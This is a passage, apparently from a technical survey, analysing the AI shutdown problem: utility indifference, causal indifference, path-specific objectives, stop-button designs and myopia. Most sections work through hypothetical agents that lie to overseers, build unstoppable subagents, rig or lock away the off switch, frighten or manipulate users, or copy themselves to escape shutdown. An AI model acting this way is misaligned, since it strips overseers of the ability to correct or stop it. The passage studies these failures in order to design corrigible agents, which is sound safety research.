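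- Agents that give extra weight to the worst outcomes, as in the philosopher Lara Buchak's *risk-weighted expected utility*. They may avoid evidence because it could be misleading.
- Agents with *imprecise credences*, which hold a range of probabilities instead of a single one. If they dislike ambiguity, they may also dislike information.
- Agents that doubt their own updating. Exact conditioning is computationally intractable in general, so real agents will approximate it at best, and an advanced agent would probably know that its updating could go wrong. Any chance of this, however small, makes it rational to refuse free information in some situation.

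A risk-weighted version of the running example shows the mechanism. Buchak's formula starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function of the chance of doing at least that well. Let the function be the square of the chance, which makes the agent cautious, and let the overseer err 30% of the time. An ordinary agent waits, since 6 − 3 = 3 is more than 2. For the cautious agent, acting is worth −10 + 0.6² × 20 = −2.8, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting leads to −10 with probability 0.12, 0 with probability 0.46 and 10 with probability 0.42, so it is worth

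−10 + 0.88² × 10 + 0.42² × 10 ≈ −0.5

The agent therefore switches itself off without asking. If it had the overseer's approval, it would act, because approval raises the chance that the act is good to 78% and the act's value to about 2.1. It avoids asking because it foresees that it would follow the answer. This is harmless here, but if shutdown were the gamble and carrying on were the safe option, then with the same numbers the agent would carry on without asking.

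The risk-weighted agent still waits if the overseer never errs, because waiting is then at least as good as acting or switching off in every case. A designer who wants a risk-averse agent therefore has to know how reliable the overseer's signals are.

Neth notes that Good's theorem can also fail under both EDT and CDT if the agent's acts correlate with the state of the world. For an EDT agent, this could undermine deference even to a perfect overseer. Suppose that agents that wait mostly come from a developer whose agents make poor proposals, so that the proposed act is good 60% of the time if the agent acts without waiting, but only 10% of the time if it waits. The EDT agent values acting at 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 and waiting at 0.1 × 10 = 1, so it acts. A CDT agent gives the proposal the same chance of being good whether it acts or waits, so it waits.

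### Misleading signals

Neth's other objection applies to agents that meet all of Good's conditions. He imagines an assistant deciding whether to book a hotel. It thinks the booking is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to its user, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40, and asking a user whose answer is always right is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. If the answer is wrong with probability ε, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so the assistant books without asking if ε is above about 1.2%.

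The error could come from a mistake in the user's judgment, but the assistant might also mishear her, or she might be lying, deceiving herself or answering strategically. Making the agent assume that people always signal their real preferences would be a poor solution, because an agent that naive about people would do badly at many tasks.

The assistant still has no reason to avoid hearing the answer. At an error rate of 2%, it could listen and then book the hotel whatever the user said, which is worth 40. Deferring is worth about 39.7, because it means giving up the option of overruling her. An agent that values information may therefore listen to a shutdown request and ignore it.

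One reply is that an agent shouldn't defer to a signal that is probably misleading. Neth accepts that the assistant is acting rationally given its prior. But the off-switch game was appealing because designers wouldn't have to specify human preferences correctly, and specifying a correct prior over those preferences is presumably just as hard. In an example he borrows from Russell, an agent has a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If it is confident enough that people would approve, it goes ahead without asking.

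Neth shows that an agent isn't guaranteed to defer, but he allows that it might do so most of the time. How often it defers depends on what people mislead it about. If they mislead it mainly about trivial matters, as in the model of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, it has more reason to ask them when the stakes are high. But lies and self-deception may be just as common in high-stakes cases, where a single irreversible act could be catastrophic.

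### Several agents, and deference as a priority

Agents that would each defer alone may not defer together. Agrawal and colleagues imagine two agents that each control an advertising campaign. Each expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other campaign −0.48, with σ and β both equal to 1. If both campaigns run, the firm splits its budget and gets a weighted average of the two values.

If the other agent is off, each agent expects 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from launching its campaign, so it prefers to wait. But if the second agent launches, the first expects −0.10 from launching too and −0.18 from waiting, because the overseer might run only the campaign that the first agent expects to lose money. The second agent reasons the same way, so both bypass the overseer. This problem doesn't arise if the value of running both campaigns is the sum of their separate values, but Agrawal and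 colleagues find that many other ways of combining the values can cause it.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) does not rely on uncertainty to produce deference. Nayebi uses lexical priority, as Benavoli and colleagues do, but applies it to five separate utility functions: deference, keeping the off switch accessible, truthfulness, low impact and, last, the task. He proves that such an agent is corrigible in one round of the partially observable game, then extends the guarantee to agents that act over many steps and create other agents, allowing for small errors in learning and planning. This avoids the file-deletion result because the agent no longer trades deference against the shared payoff. The designer still has to define deference and train the agent to recognise it, and a sign error in the deference function would be as damaging as the one in Carey's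 example.

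## Compensating the agent for being shut down

Utility indifference can be applied to an agent that does not care what its overseer wants. When someone presses the off switch, the agent receives enough utility to make up for what it expected to lose from the press. If the amount is exactly right, the agent gains nothing by preventing or causing the press.

### The correction term

Let a₁ be the agent's first act in the three-step model. Soares and colleagues give the agent this utility function:

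- U = U_N if there is no press
- U = U_S + f(a₁) if there is a press

The payment is

f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁]

The first term is a bonus for what the agent would have achieved without a press. The second is a penalty that cancels what it expects to get from U_S.

In the earlier example, the no-press case is worth 10 and shutdown is worth 4. If the agent leaves the overseer alone, the compensation f is 10 − 4 = 6, so a press is worth 4 + 6 = 10. If it lies, the effort lowers the no-press case to 9 and f to 5, so a press is worth 9. The agent therefore gets 10 by being honest and 9 by lying, however likely a press is. If the agent wins the lottery and the no-press case rises to 20, f rises to 16, so a press is also worth 20.

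The definition looks circular, because f depends on what the agent will do after a press, which depends on U, which contains f. But f depends only on the first act. At the second step it adds the same amount to every option, so it can't change which option is best. The calculation can therefore run in this order:

1. Find the second act that maximises U_S after a press.
2. Find the second act that maximises U_N after no press.
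3. Work out the two expectations for each first act.
4. Subtract one from the other to get f.

An agent that acts many times needs a bonus and a penalty for every partial history of acts and observations.

### Behaviour before and after the press

Soares and colleagues prove that after the button is pressed, this agent acts like one that maximises U_S, because f no longer affects its choice (Theorem 3).

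Before a press, it ranks its first acts by E[U_N | no press; a₁] alone (Theorem 4). In the no-press case, this is simply the expected value of U. In the press case, the expected value is

E[U_S | press; a₁] + E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁]

and the U_S terms cancel. Both cases have the same value, so the probability of a press drops out. The agent will not give up any of this value to make a press more or less likely.

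When it chooses its first act, the agent therefore behaves exactly like a U_N maximiser that is certain no press will come (Theorem 5). It doesn't believe this and may predict the press accurately, but the prediction doesn't affect what it does. This leads to two failures.

### Subagents that ignore the button

Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that is starting a construction project and writing the software for its heavy machinery. It could make the software halt the machinery safely when someone presses the shutdown button. Suppose the effort of doing so lowers U_N by 0.01, while machinery that keeps running after a press lowers U_S by 1,000.

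| Machinery | U_N without a press | U_S after a press | Payment f | Total after a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halts after a press | 9.99 | 0 | 9.99 | 9.99 |
| Ignores the press | 10 | −1,000 | 1,010 | 10 |

The agent builds the machinery that ignores the press, because the payment rises to cover the whole loss of 1,000. Theorem 6 implies that it does this however small the gain under U_N and however large the loss under U_S. After a press it would try to stop the machinery, but by then it may be unable to.

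Arbital traces the same fault in Armstrong's 2010 proposal to the minus sign in front of the shutdown utility, U_S. If the agent keeps recalculating its payment, it disapproves now of the payments it will use later. If the utility function already includes those recalculations, anything that hurts the agent's later performance under U_S raises the payment to match. The agent then behaves as if U_S didn't matter, and a self-modifying agent won't keep its shutdown function. According to Soares and colleagues, a later version by Armstrong avoids the subagent failure but still leads the agent to take bad gambles.

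The failure is hard to remove because it comes from a conflict between two of the five properties that Soares and colleagues wanted. An agent that acts exactly like a U_N maximiser before the shutdown button is pressed has to take every gain in U_N, including gains from making its subagents unstoppable. Requiring it to keep them stoppable above all else would be no better, since it might use enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

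*Simplifying Corrigibility*, a forum post, proposes moving the requirement into U_N. It treats building an unstoppable subagent as one irreversible disaster among many, like starting a nuclear war, and suggests a U_N that favours low-impact, reversible outcomes. In the machinery example, a U_N penalty of more than 0.01 would be enough. The penalty has to apply even without a press, because this agent ignores anything that matters only after a press. This seems the most direct repair, but it relies on U_N, whose flaws the off switch was meant to guard against. The post also concedes that nobody has a ready-made way to specify low impact.

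### The coin and the arm

The second failure is managing the news. In Soares and colleagues' example, U_N is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. The agent can either watch the toss or build a tiny arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. Assume that any other press is independent of the coin.

- If the agent watches, heads has a probability of 0.5 given no press, so watching scores 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5.
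- If it builds the arm, there is no press only when the coin lands heads, so building scores 1 × 10 = 10.

The agent builds the arm, and would give up almost 5 to do so. Theorem 4 doesn't prevent this, because the arm changes both the probability of a press and which outcomes coincide with one. The second change raises the quantity that the agent maximises.

The agent also has the reverse incentive. If an arm already exists that presses the button on heads, the agent will remove it, because leaving it in place scores 0. If the programmers tend to shut the agent down when it receives news it considers very good, it has reason to change the programmers. An agent that can't reach the button could commit to doing damage whenever things go badly, so that somebody presses the button. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* (2025), a forum post that reproduces material from MIRI, describes an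 agent that terrifies its user after every setback for this reason.

None of this requires the agent to reason evidentially about its own act. A CDT agent knows that the arm has no effect on the coin, so it gives heads and tails a probability of 0.5 each, and expects 10 after heads and U_S + f after tails. The evidential step is in f's term E[U_N | no press; a₁], which conditions on no press. With the arm in place, no press implies that the coin landed heads, so this term is 10. The payment therefore raises the tails case to 10 as well, and the agent's causal calculation gives 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 10. If both acts were scored under do(no press) instead, the coin would stay at even odds and each act would score 5.

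The penalty term conditions on the press too, but this does no damage at the first step because the term cancels.

### Three goals for indifference

Armstrong and O'Rourke distinguish three things that a designer might want from an indifference method, which helps to explain what went wrong.

- *Event-dependent reward*: the agent's reward depends on some event, but the agent has no reason to change the event's probability.
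- *Effective disbelief*: the agent acts as if some event could never happen.
- *Seamless transition*: the agent pursues one reward up to a certain point and another afterwards, and acts beforehand as if it didn't expect the change.

Simply switching from U_N to U_S after a press aims at the first goal but, as the lying agent showed, misses it.

Effective disbelief turns out to be easy if the agent can't influence the event. Let the event be Z, and give the agent a constant reward c if Z happens and its usual reward R if it doesn't. Its expected reward is

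P(Z) × c + P(not Z) × E[R | not Z]

The agent can't change either probability, so it can only try to raise E[R | not Z], which is what it would do if it thought Z impossible. This is Armstrong and O'Rourke's Theorem 13. In their concert example, a robot receives its usual reward only when a human does a spot-check. It therefore acts as if humans checked everyone, and gives wristbands only to people it believes are old enough.

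The agent with the arm also acts as if the button press were impossible. But it can influence the press, so the theorem's condition fails and the disbelief becomes a way to manage the news. Effective disbelief therefore suits a shutdown decided by a lottery the agent can't tamper with, but not one triggered by an ordinary button.

For seamless transition, Armstrong and O'Rourke use a *corrective reward*. In the terms used here, the agent receives this payment at the moment of the switch:

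best expected U_N given h − expected U_S given h

where h is everything the agent has observed so far. They prove that the agent then acts optimally for the first reward before the switch and for the second after it (Theorem 17).

Without a corrective reward, the concert robot expects 0.99 per attendee if it gives everyone a wristband, and about 0.50 if it gives them only to people who look old enough. A corrective reward after the wristband decision cancels the profit from later drink sales, leaving only the expected penalty for wrong wristbands. That penalty is 1/200 if everyone gets one and 1/300 if the robot goes by appearance. The robot therefore goes by appearance, then serves anyone who has a wristband.

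### Fixing the payment at the moment of the press

A commenter on *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* illustrates this kind of payment with two people walking around London. Bob is heading for Tower Bridge and will get £1 for every minute left until midnight when he arrives. Alice carries a radio transmitter, and if anyone presses its button, Bob's destination changes to St Paul's Cathedral. A device then uses his location to estimate his travel time to each place, and adjusts his reward so that he expects the same amount as before. If he is 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 from the cathedral, he gets an extra £10.

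Bob has no reason to press the button himself or to keep Alice from pressing it. He also gains nothing by arranging for it to be pressed when he gets bad news. If a traffic jam adds 30 minutes to his journey, he expects £30 less, and a press at that point would still leave him expecting £30 less. The payment f(a₁) does not adjust for such news because it depends only on the agent's first act, not on later events.

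The same change removes the profit from the arm, provided that the payment takes account of the coin.

| How the payment is calculated | Watch the coin | Build the arm |
|---|---|---|
| From the first act, given no press | 5 | 10 |
| At the press, knowing how the coin landed | 5 | 5 |
| At the press, not knowing how the coin landed | 5 | 7.5 |

In the last row, the device still values the no-press case at 5 when the arm presses the button, so the agent gets 10 after heads and 5 after tails. Bob could exploit the same gap if he knew of a road closure that the device had missed. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require the calculation to use the agent's own estimate of how the world works, even where that estimate is wrong. This is easier if the agent does the calculation itself. If a separate device relies on the agent's reports, the agent has reason to exaggerate how well it was doing.

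Small errors in the compensation also matter, which is one reason *Simplifying Corrigibility* calls indifference a fragile, knife-edge solution. If influencing the overseer lowers the agent's utility by only 0.1, as in the earlier example, the agent gains by preventing the press when the compensation is more than 0.25 too low, and by provoking it when the compensation is more than 0.25 too high.

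*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) tests the need for such compensation in a simulated car factory. The agent earns 2 for each petrol car until people press a button to stop petrol production, and loses 2 for each one after that. An electric car earns 1 both before and after the press. Without lobbying, people press the button after six steps, but the agent can build nine cars instead of ten and use the spare capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press. With these rewards, it lobbies for a later one. Raising the reward for an electric car after the press to exactly 2 stops the lobbying. At 1.5 the agent still lobbies for delay, and at 2.5 it lobbies for an earlier press. Holtman therefore has the agent calculate the balancing amount itself when people press the button.

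Holtman claims that the resulting agent has all five properties that Soares and colleagues wanted, including the one about subagents, and proves that the design works in a large class of non-hostile worlds. The claim about subagents is hard to reconcile with Theorem 6, because a payment that cancels U_S also grows when the agent builds something it can't stop. Designers who want to rely on the result should check what the proof assumes about subagents. Holtman's 2020 revision mentions later work on an agent that satisfies all five properties but is still less corrigible than people would like.

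### No preparation for a press

The commenter thinks the narrow problem is solved, meaning that a designer can switch an agent between two goals at any moment without giving it a reason to control the switch. Nobody seems to have replied directly. MIRI's general complaint is that such schemes amount to believing the button can never be pressed. This is partly true of Bob, who doesn't manage the news but does plan his route as if no press were coming.

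The commenter also points this out. Suppose Bob could take a detour that adds one minute to his journey if he goes to the bridge but saves 20 minutes if he has to go to the cathedral. With even odds of a press, the detour would save 9.5 minutes on average. Bob still refuses it because he would lose £1 either way. If there is no press, he arrives a minute later. If there is one, the device pays him £21 less than it would have on the direct route, while the 20 minutes he saves are worth only £20.

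Preparing for shutdown includes saving work, leaving machinery in a safe state and keeping subagents within reach of the button. The subagent failure is therefore a special case of the failure to prepare, and fixing the payment at the moment of the press doesn't remove it. When the goal is a seamless transition, this lack of preparation is intended, since the agent is supposed to act as if it didn't expect the change.

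Armstrong and O'Rourke acknowledge that the agent also has no reason to protect the corrective reward, since it would neither gain nor lose by deleting it. They suggest subtracting slightly less than the full expected U_S, say 99%. The agent then keeps the other 1% after a press, which gives it some reason to preserve the corrective reward and to prepare for a press. But this incentive is weak. Even if a press were certain, Bob would accept a one-minute delay only if it saved him more than about 100 minutes on the way to the cathedral. If U_S is positive, the agent also has a slight reason to cause a press.

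*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) avoids subtracting U_S. The agent can refuse any shutdown request without penalty. Its reward for an act is what it would expect that act to achieve if it refused, plus a small bonus if it accepts. Blocking requests in advance therefore wastes effort, and the bonus makes accepting better than refusing. The design works only if the agent cares about nothing but its current reward. Since that reward assumes a refusal, the agent still has no reason of its own to prepare for shutdown, and Hudson adds a separate extension to make any agents it creates corrigible too.

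## Making the agent ignore its influence on the button

An agent with a compensation payment manages the news because its designer calculated the payment by conditioning on the press. Causal indifference replaces the conditioning with an intervention. The agent chooses the policy that maximises

E[U_N | do(no press)] + E[U_S | do(press)]

In each term, something outside the model has set the button, so the agent cannot change the button's position. Chris Olah had the underlying idea, and Jessica Taylor formalised it in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* (2016). Their example is an agent that maximises its reward signal but ignores any effect it has through the source code of the program that computes the reward, so it gains nothing by rewriting that program.

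The agent with the coin now has no reason to build an arm, because watching and building both score 5 on the U_N term and are worth the same under U_S. It won't lie either. In the earlier example, lying lowers the score without a press from 10 to 9 and leaves the score with a press at 4, so honesty totals 14 and lying totals 13, regardless of how likely a press is.

Causal indifference also gives the agent a reason to keep its subagents stoppable. In the construction example, the loss of 1,000 from machinery that keeps running after a press now counts in full, so machinery that halts scores 9.99 and the alternative scores −990. Even if a designer weights the two terms unequally, the agent will still build the stoppable version unless the weight on U_S is below about one in 100,000.

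The agent also prepares for a press in other ways. With equal weights, Bob, the traveller in London, now takes the detour that adds one minute on the way to the bridge and saves 20 on the way to the cathedral. He would take it even if Alice pressed her button on only one trip in a thousand, when the detour would waste almost a minute on average. How much the agent prepares depends on the weights, which need not match the real chance of a press.

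Carey and Everitt prove that causal indifference produces a shutdown instructable policy (obedient, cautious, and sure to keep the overseer vigilant) under two conditions. At least one obedient policy must exist, and the policies that the objective favours must be cautious and keep the overseer vigilant. Utility indifference also requires that obedience remain possible after whichever first act the agent prefers. In the proof, U_S is a penalty for failing to shut down that must outweigh anything the agent could gain by disobeying. If the agent can get at most 10 from U_N, a penalty of more than 2,000 rules out policies that fail to shut down 1% of the time. Ruling out rarer failures requires a larger penalty. The vigilance condition is the weak point, since it assumes that an agent with no reason to influence the request will leave the overseer able to make it.

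### Building the intervention

Nobody can reach into the world from outside and set the button, so Taylor simulates the intervention with a hidden three-sided die.

- With a tiny probability ε, the die triggers a mechanism that holds the button up.
- With the same probability, it triggers a mechanism that pushes the button down.
- Otherwise the button works normally.

The agent sees the button but not the die. It receives U_N only if the die held the button up, U_S only if the die pushed it down, and nothing if the die did neither. In every case that counts, physical force on the button has no effect, so the agent gains nothing by causing or preventing a push. It still obeys an ordinary press because it can't tell it from a press by the die, after which it should maximise U_S. Before it sees the button, it has reason to gather resources, which a designer may not want, and to put off important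 decisions, because it will soon learn which utility function counts.

Armstrong and O'Rourke describe two related constructions. Their *policy counterfactual* makes the reward depend on what would have happened if the agent had followed some default policy from the start. For the concert robot, the default is to check everyone's ID. Actually doing this would work poorly, with an expected reward of −1 per attendee, but the robot doesn't have to do it. It only has to serve the people who would have had a wristband under that policy, which means everyone who is old enough, so it gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are adults.

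For an off switch, the default could be doing nothing, and the agent would ask whether the overseer would have pressed the button if it had done nothing. The agent can't influence the answer, but the answer can differ from what the overseer actually does. If she presses the button because the agent has started a fire, the agent carries on, since she wouldn't have pressed it had the agent done nothing. Armstrong and O'Rourke accept that this construction is no use to people who want actual control.

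Their *causal counterfactual* keeps the agent responsive to the real button. The designer finds two events that the agent can't influence, one that happens only if there is a press and one that happens only if there isn't. The agent receives U_S if the first happens and U_N if the second does. Each event must be independent of the utility attached to it, and at least one must remain possible whatever the agent has observed. Once a press is certain, the no-press event is impossible, so only U_S is left to maximise. Taylor's die supplies two such events, as do the human spot-checks at the concert. The robot gains from serving a drink only if a human has checked the attendee and found a valid ID, and loses if the human found none, so giving out more wristbands no longer raises its profit at the bar.

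### Where the agent goes wrong

A causally indifferent agent acts as if the button's position had no cause. Taylor described two problems with this and credited Eliezer Yudkowsky with pointing out the second.

One problem is that the agent accepts bets it is sure to lose. Suppose a bet costs 0.1 and pays 1 if the overseer tries to press the button and the button stays up, and she has a 0.5 chance of trying. Under do(no press), the button stays up even when she tries, so the agent expects to gain 0.5 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.4. In reality the button works, so the agent loses 0.1 every time. Anyone who knows the button works could sell the agent such bets until it ran out of money.

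The other problem is more dangerous. An overseer whose button fails will try something else, such as cutting the power. Suppose this reduces U_N from 10 to 0. The agent plans for a world in which the button has stayed up, so if the overseer tries to press it half the time, leaving her alone scores only 0.5 × 10 = 5 on the U_N term. The lie from the earlier example lowers the chance of an attempt to 0.1 and U_N without a power cut to 9, so it scores 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. The agent therefore lies to prevent a power cut that the overseer would never have needed. The agent still has a reason to influence the overseer, even though the intervention removed its reason to influence the button. People could promise never to shut the agent down any other way, but Taylor considers that brittle and unrealistic, and it would also take away their last resort.

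The agent also ignores warnings that the button will be pressed. Suppose it sees a fair coin land, then makes either a paperclip or a staple, and then somebody presses the button if the coin landed heads. A paperclip is worth 3 if the button is pressed, a staple is worth 2 if it isn't, and anything else is worth nothing. The best policy is to make a paperclip after heads and a staple after tails, which earns 2.5 on average. But under both interventions, the coin is independent of the button. With equal weights on the interventions, the agent assigns a score of 1.5 to making a paperclip every time and 1.25 to following the coin. It therefore always makes a paperclip and earns 1.5 on average.

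In the same way, a causally indifferent agent that sees its overseer walking towards the off switch has no more reason to start winding down than it had the day before. Ideally, the agent would respond to signs of a coming press without trying to affect the press. Causal indifference stops it from trying to affect the press, but also from responding to the signs.

Finally, an agent may benefit from manipulation for reasons unrelated to the button press. In Carey and Everitt's Example 25, half of overseers want the agent to shut down, but a manipulated overseer may fail to ask. Manipulation also brings the agent a separate bonus. For instance, a chatbot might flatter users to sell subscriptions, and the flattery might also stop them from leaving. Under both utility indifference and causal indifference, the agent chooses to manipulate the overseer and then obey. An overseer who wanted a shutdown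 but failed to ask for it gets −4, and the average over all overseers is −1/4, below the 0 they would get from shutdown. The agent has no incentive to control the request; it manipulates to get the bonus, and the overseer's loss of vigilance is a side effect.

### Blocking more than one path

Causal indifference cuts the path from the agent's first decision to the request. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, generalise this to any part of the world that a designer wants the agent not to use as a means. They call such a part *delicate* if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate, as people's political beliefs are. Under a *path-specific objective*, the agent values an act a by

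U(a, Z_ā)

where Z is the delicate part of the world and Z_ā is the state it would have been in after a default act ā. Everything else responds to a as usual. No path then leads from the act through Z to utility, so the agent has no control incentive on Z.

In the demonstration, an agent is hurrying to an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1 and the short path earns 10, but a person is blocking the short path, and the agent can push him into a river. An ordinary agent pushes him and earns 10. An agent that treats his position as delicate evaluates each act as if he were still on the path, so it goes the long way. If this agent makes a random move 10% of the time, it sometimes knocks him in by accident and then takes the short path, which raises its average reward to 1.43.

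Farquhar and colleagues consider that flexibility an advantage. For an off switch it also has a drawback, because an agent that has broken the button by accident will keep operating without it. Corrigibility, as Soares and colleagues define it, would require the agent to repair the button or report the damage.

The designer has to choose the default and estimate what the delicate state would have been under it. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to simulate a trusted policy. If that is impossible, the designer can use a rule for how the state normally changes, or freeze it at its present value. The estimate must not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly, or the control incentive returns. Beyond a single time step, experiments can't identify these path-specific effects without further assumptions, so the designer needs a good simulator or a causal model.

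Removing the incentive makes an agent safe only if the delicate state is also *stable*, meaning that unintended effects on it are unlikely to be harmful. Farquhar and colleagues tested this with a simulated recommendation system in which users grow more interested in whatever they see. Treating users' preferences as delicate slowed but didn't stop their drift, with little loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift.

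A designer worried about Taylor's second problem could treat the overseer's whole state of mind as delicate, not just her request. The agent would then gain nothing by placating her, but it would also gain nothing by keeping her informed. Example 25 would remain a problem wherever the bonus doesn't depend on what she thinks.

### One component for each button state

Another design builds the agent from two components, either of which can veto any act and make the agent take a default act instead. Given what they have observed, one component maximises E[U_N | do(no press)] and the other maximises E[U_S | do(press)]. Each plans as though its assumption about the button will hold, so each will agree to give the other full control if it doesn't. Once the button has or hasn't been pressed, the component that assumed correctly takes control.

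The veto protects U_S better than a sum does. In a sum with equal weights, a gain of 2,000 under U_N can justify machinery that lowers U_S by 1,000. The veto rules out any act that is worse than the default under U_S, however large the gain under U_N. The design can also handle a button that people may press at any time, by using one component for each possible time of the first press.

An early critic argued that the components would agree to rig the button after winning a lottery. That argument depended on conditioning, and the critic dropped it once the designers pointed out that the components intervene. Other objections have held up better:

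- Neither component gains by giving people access to the button. Both have staked everything on its position, so both would like it in a vault full of sensors, where nobody can cut the wires or block the camera.
- The agent still takes bad bets with outsiders. The designers suggest a third component that trades on ordinary beliefs, but they don't know whether it would bring back the incentive to influence the button.
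- If the default is to do nothing, the shutdown component may veto all work. U_S has to reward it for letting the agent do something useful.
- The components might agree to let the button's first reading settle control for good. If nobody presses in the first round, the U_N component then has no further use for the button. The two-step version escapes this because it has only one reading.

The designers also accept that the agent has no reason to protect its overseers, so neither component will necessarily rule out an act that happens to kill them.

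### Intervening on the wish to press

The *stop button* proposal moves the intervention one step back, from the button to the people who might press it. Let B be 1 if somebody presses the button and the agent shuts down, and 0 otherwise. The agent maximises

E[B | do(people want to press)] + E[U_N | do(nobody wants to press)]

This fixes two of the earlier faults. An agent that locks the button in a vault loses the first term, because people who want to press the button can't. Taylor's problem of resistance also disappears, because in the world where U_N counts, nobody tries to shut the agent down by any means. But the agent's world model needs a variable that reliably represents whether people want to press the button, which is harder to define than the button's position.

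The relative size of the terms matters too. If U_N is worth 1,000 and accidental presses would reduce it by 0.2%, disabling the button gains 2 in one term and loses at most 1 in the other. B would have to be much larger than 1 to prevent this.

One critic described an agent that starts the day by frightening people. If they reach for the button, it concludes that it is in the world where they want to press it, and shuts down. If they don't, it concludes that U_N counts and that it is free to pursue U_N. The proposal's author replied that the agent should train in worlds where people's wishes can change at any moment, whatever it does, so that no single test can settle what they want. The critic considered this progress but still doubted that training would produce such an agent. In the real world nobody fixes people's wishes from outside, and a capable system might notice the difference and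 behave in ways its training didn't cover.

The critic also pointed out that the agent could build a copy with no button and then let people shut down the original. B counts only the original's shutdown, so the agent incurs no penalty for making the copy. The author conceded this and hoped that a measure of the agent's overall impact would solve the problem. Causal indifference with a U_S that counts subagents already handles this case better.

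### Predictions and simulated buttons

All these designs leave open how the agent evaluates its own acts. When the overseer pressed the button only if she expected compliance, an FDT agent had reason to adopt a rule of resisting. Causal indifference removes that reason, because her forecast affected the outcome only by determining whether she pressed. Under do(no press), complying and resisting are both worth 10. Under do(press), complying is worth 0 and resisting −5, so the agent complies.

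However, widening the intervention can do harm. In the earlier case, where the overseer schedules a shutdown if it forecasts tampering, an FDT agent left the switch alone because tampering made the scheduled shutdown more likely. If the designer's intervention holds the scheduled shutdown fixed as well as the button, the agent no longer counts this effect. Tampering then adds 1 whether or not a shutdown is coming, so the FDT agent tampers, as a CDT agent does.

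An overseer might test a copy of the agent with a simulated button and use the result to decide whether to deploy the original. An FDT agent's rule also determines what the copy does, so if the intervention covers only the physical button, the agent can still gain by influencing whether the simulated one is pressed. One designer of the component scheme suggests intervening on every simulated instance of the button as well. That requires defining what counts as an instance, and MacAskill's doubts about whether two systems run the same algorithm also apply to buttons.

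### Indifference and sensible bets

*An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* shows that even a cleverer objective would have some flaw like Taylor's bad bets. The proof uses two conditions.

- *Sane pure bets*: if two acts make a press equally likely, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected utility.
- *Weak indifference*: if one act has the higher expected utility given a press, and also given no press, the agent prefers it.

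The original example is a war between two countries, but the same numbers can also be used for an off switch. The agent can provoke the overseer, which makes the chance of a press 0.9, or reassure her, which makes it 0.1. It can also bet on whether she will press. A winning bet pays 1, and betting on the more likely outcome costs a fee of 0.1.

| Act | Utility if no press | Utility if press | Expected utility |
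|---|---|---|---|
| Provoke, bet on no press | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Provoke, bet on a press | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Reassure, bet on a press | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Reassure, bet on no press | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.8 |

Sane betting requires the agent to prefer the second act to the first and the fourth to the third. Weak indifference requires it to prefer the third to the second and the first to the fourth, because the preferred act in each pair is better by 0.1 in both columns. Any agent that satisfies both conditions therefore has cyclic preferences, since it prefers the first act to the fourth, the fourth to the third, the third to the second and the second to the first. A similar case exists for any utility function that gives at least two outcomes different values.

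A causally indifferent agent no longer bets sensibly. If the same utility counts in both branches with equal weights, the first and third acts score 1 and the others 0.8, so the agent takes the free bet on the less likely outcome and gives up 0.7. The bets can be far worse when different things count in each branch. The proof's author describes an agent with the compensation payment of Soares and colleagues that will risk a million paperclips to win one by betting that nobody presses the button. A causally indifferent agent would accept the same bet if its U_S ignored paperclips.

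Neither condition is clearly right for a corrigible agent. A commenter on *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* imagines an AI that can raise human intelligence either through careful studies or with a virus that also makes people love the AI. Nobody would press the button either way, and the virus works sooner, so sane betting favours the virus. The commenter proposes a weighted form of causal indifference instead, but is less confident that it would work under FDT.

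Weak indifference has its own flaw, because it conditions on whether the button is pressed. In the earlier example, a coin is worth 10 on heads and 0 on tails. Suppose one arm presses the button after every tails and 80% of heads, while another presses it after only 20% of tails. When the button isn't pressed, the first arm is worth 10 on average and the second about 5.6. When it is pressed, they are worth about 4.4 and 0. The agent must therefore prefer the first arm, even if choosing it reduces the payoff by 0.5, although this arm raises the chance of a press from 10% to 90% and has no effect on the coin.

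Stating weak indifference with do(press) and do(no press) removes this fault, since both arms are then worth 5 before costs. But the contradiction remains, because utility in the betting table depends only on the act and the button, so conditioning and intervening give the same numbers. A designer who wants an agent that never pays to influence the press has to accept that it will make some bad bets. The designer can at most limit the damage, for example by restricting whom the agent may bet with and how much it may stake.

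## Myopic agents: limiting which consequences count

Causal indifference makes an agent ignore its influence on one variable, the button. A myopic agent ignores a class of consequences, so the designer doesn't have to list everything the agent might tamper with. The designer can limit consequences by time, counting only effects within a short period, or by channel, excluding effects through other agents.

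### A short horizon

Most of what an agent loses by being shut down is future reward. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 at every step while it is on, and multiplies a reward k steps away by γᵏ, where γ is its discount factor. If pressing the off switch would take effect from the next step, preventing the press is worth γ + γ² + γ³ + …, or γ/(1 − γ). That is 99 if γ is 0.99, 1 if γ is 0.5, and 0 if γ is 0, in which case the agent won't give up anything to prevent the press or to cause it.

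A myopic agent still cares about an off-switch press that takes effect before it collects its current reward, so its horizon has to be short compared with the time it would need to interfere. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) considers agents that care only about reward on the current episode, meaning the set of actions that share a reward with the current action. An agent rewarded after building a single training environment has little time to seize control first, while an agent that regards its whole deployment as one episode has plenty of time.

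Myopia limits which consequences an agent values, but the agent may still reason about later ones. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* (2023) gives the example of a model whose only objective is to predict the next chess move, but which has to look several moves ahead to do so. A short horizon also can't make up for a bad goal, since a perfectly myopic agent could aim to have the off switch broken by the end of the current step.

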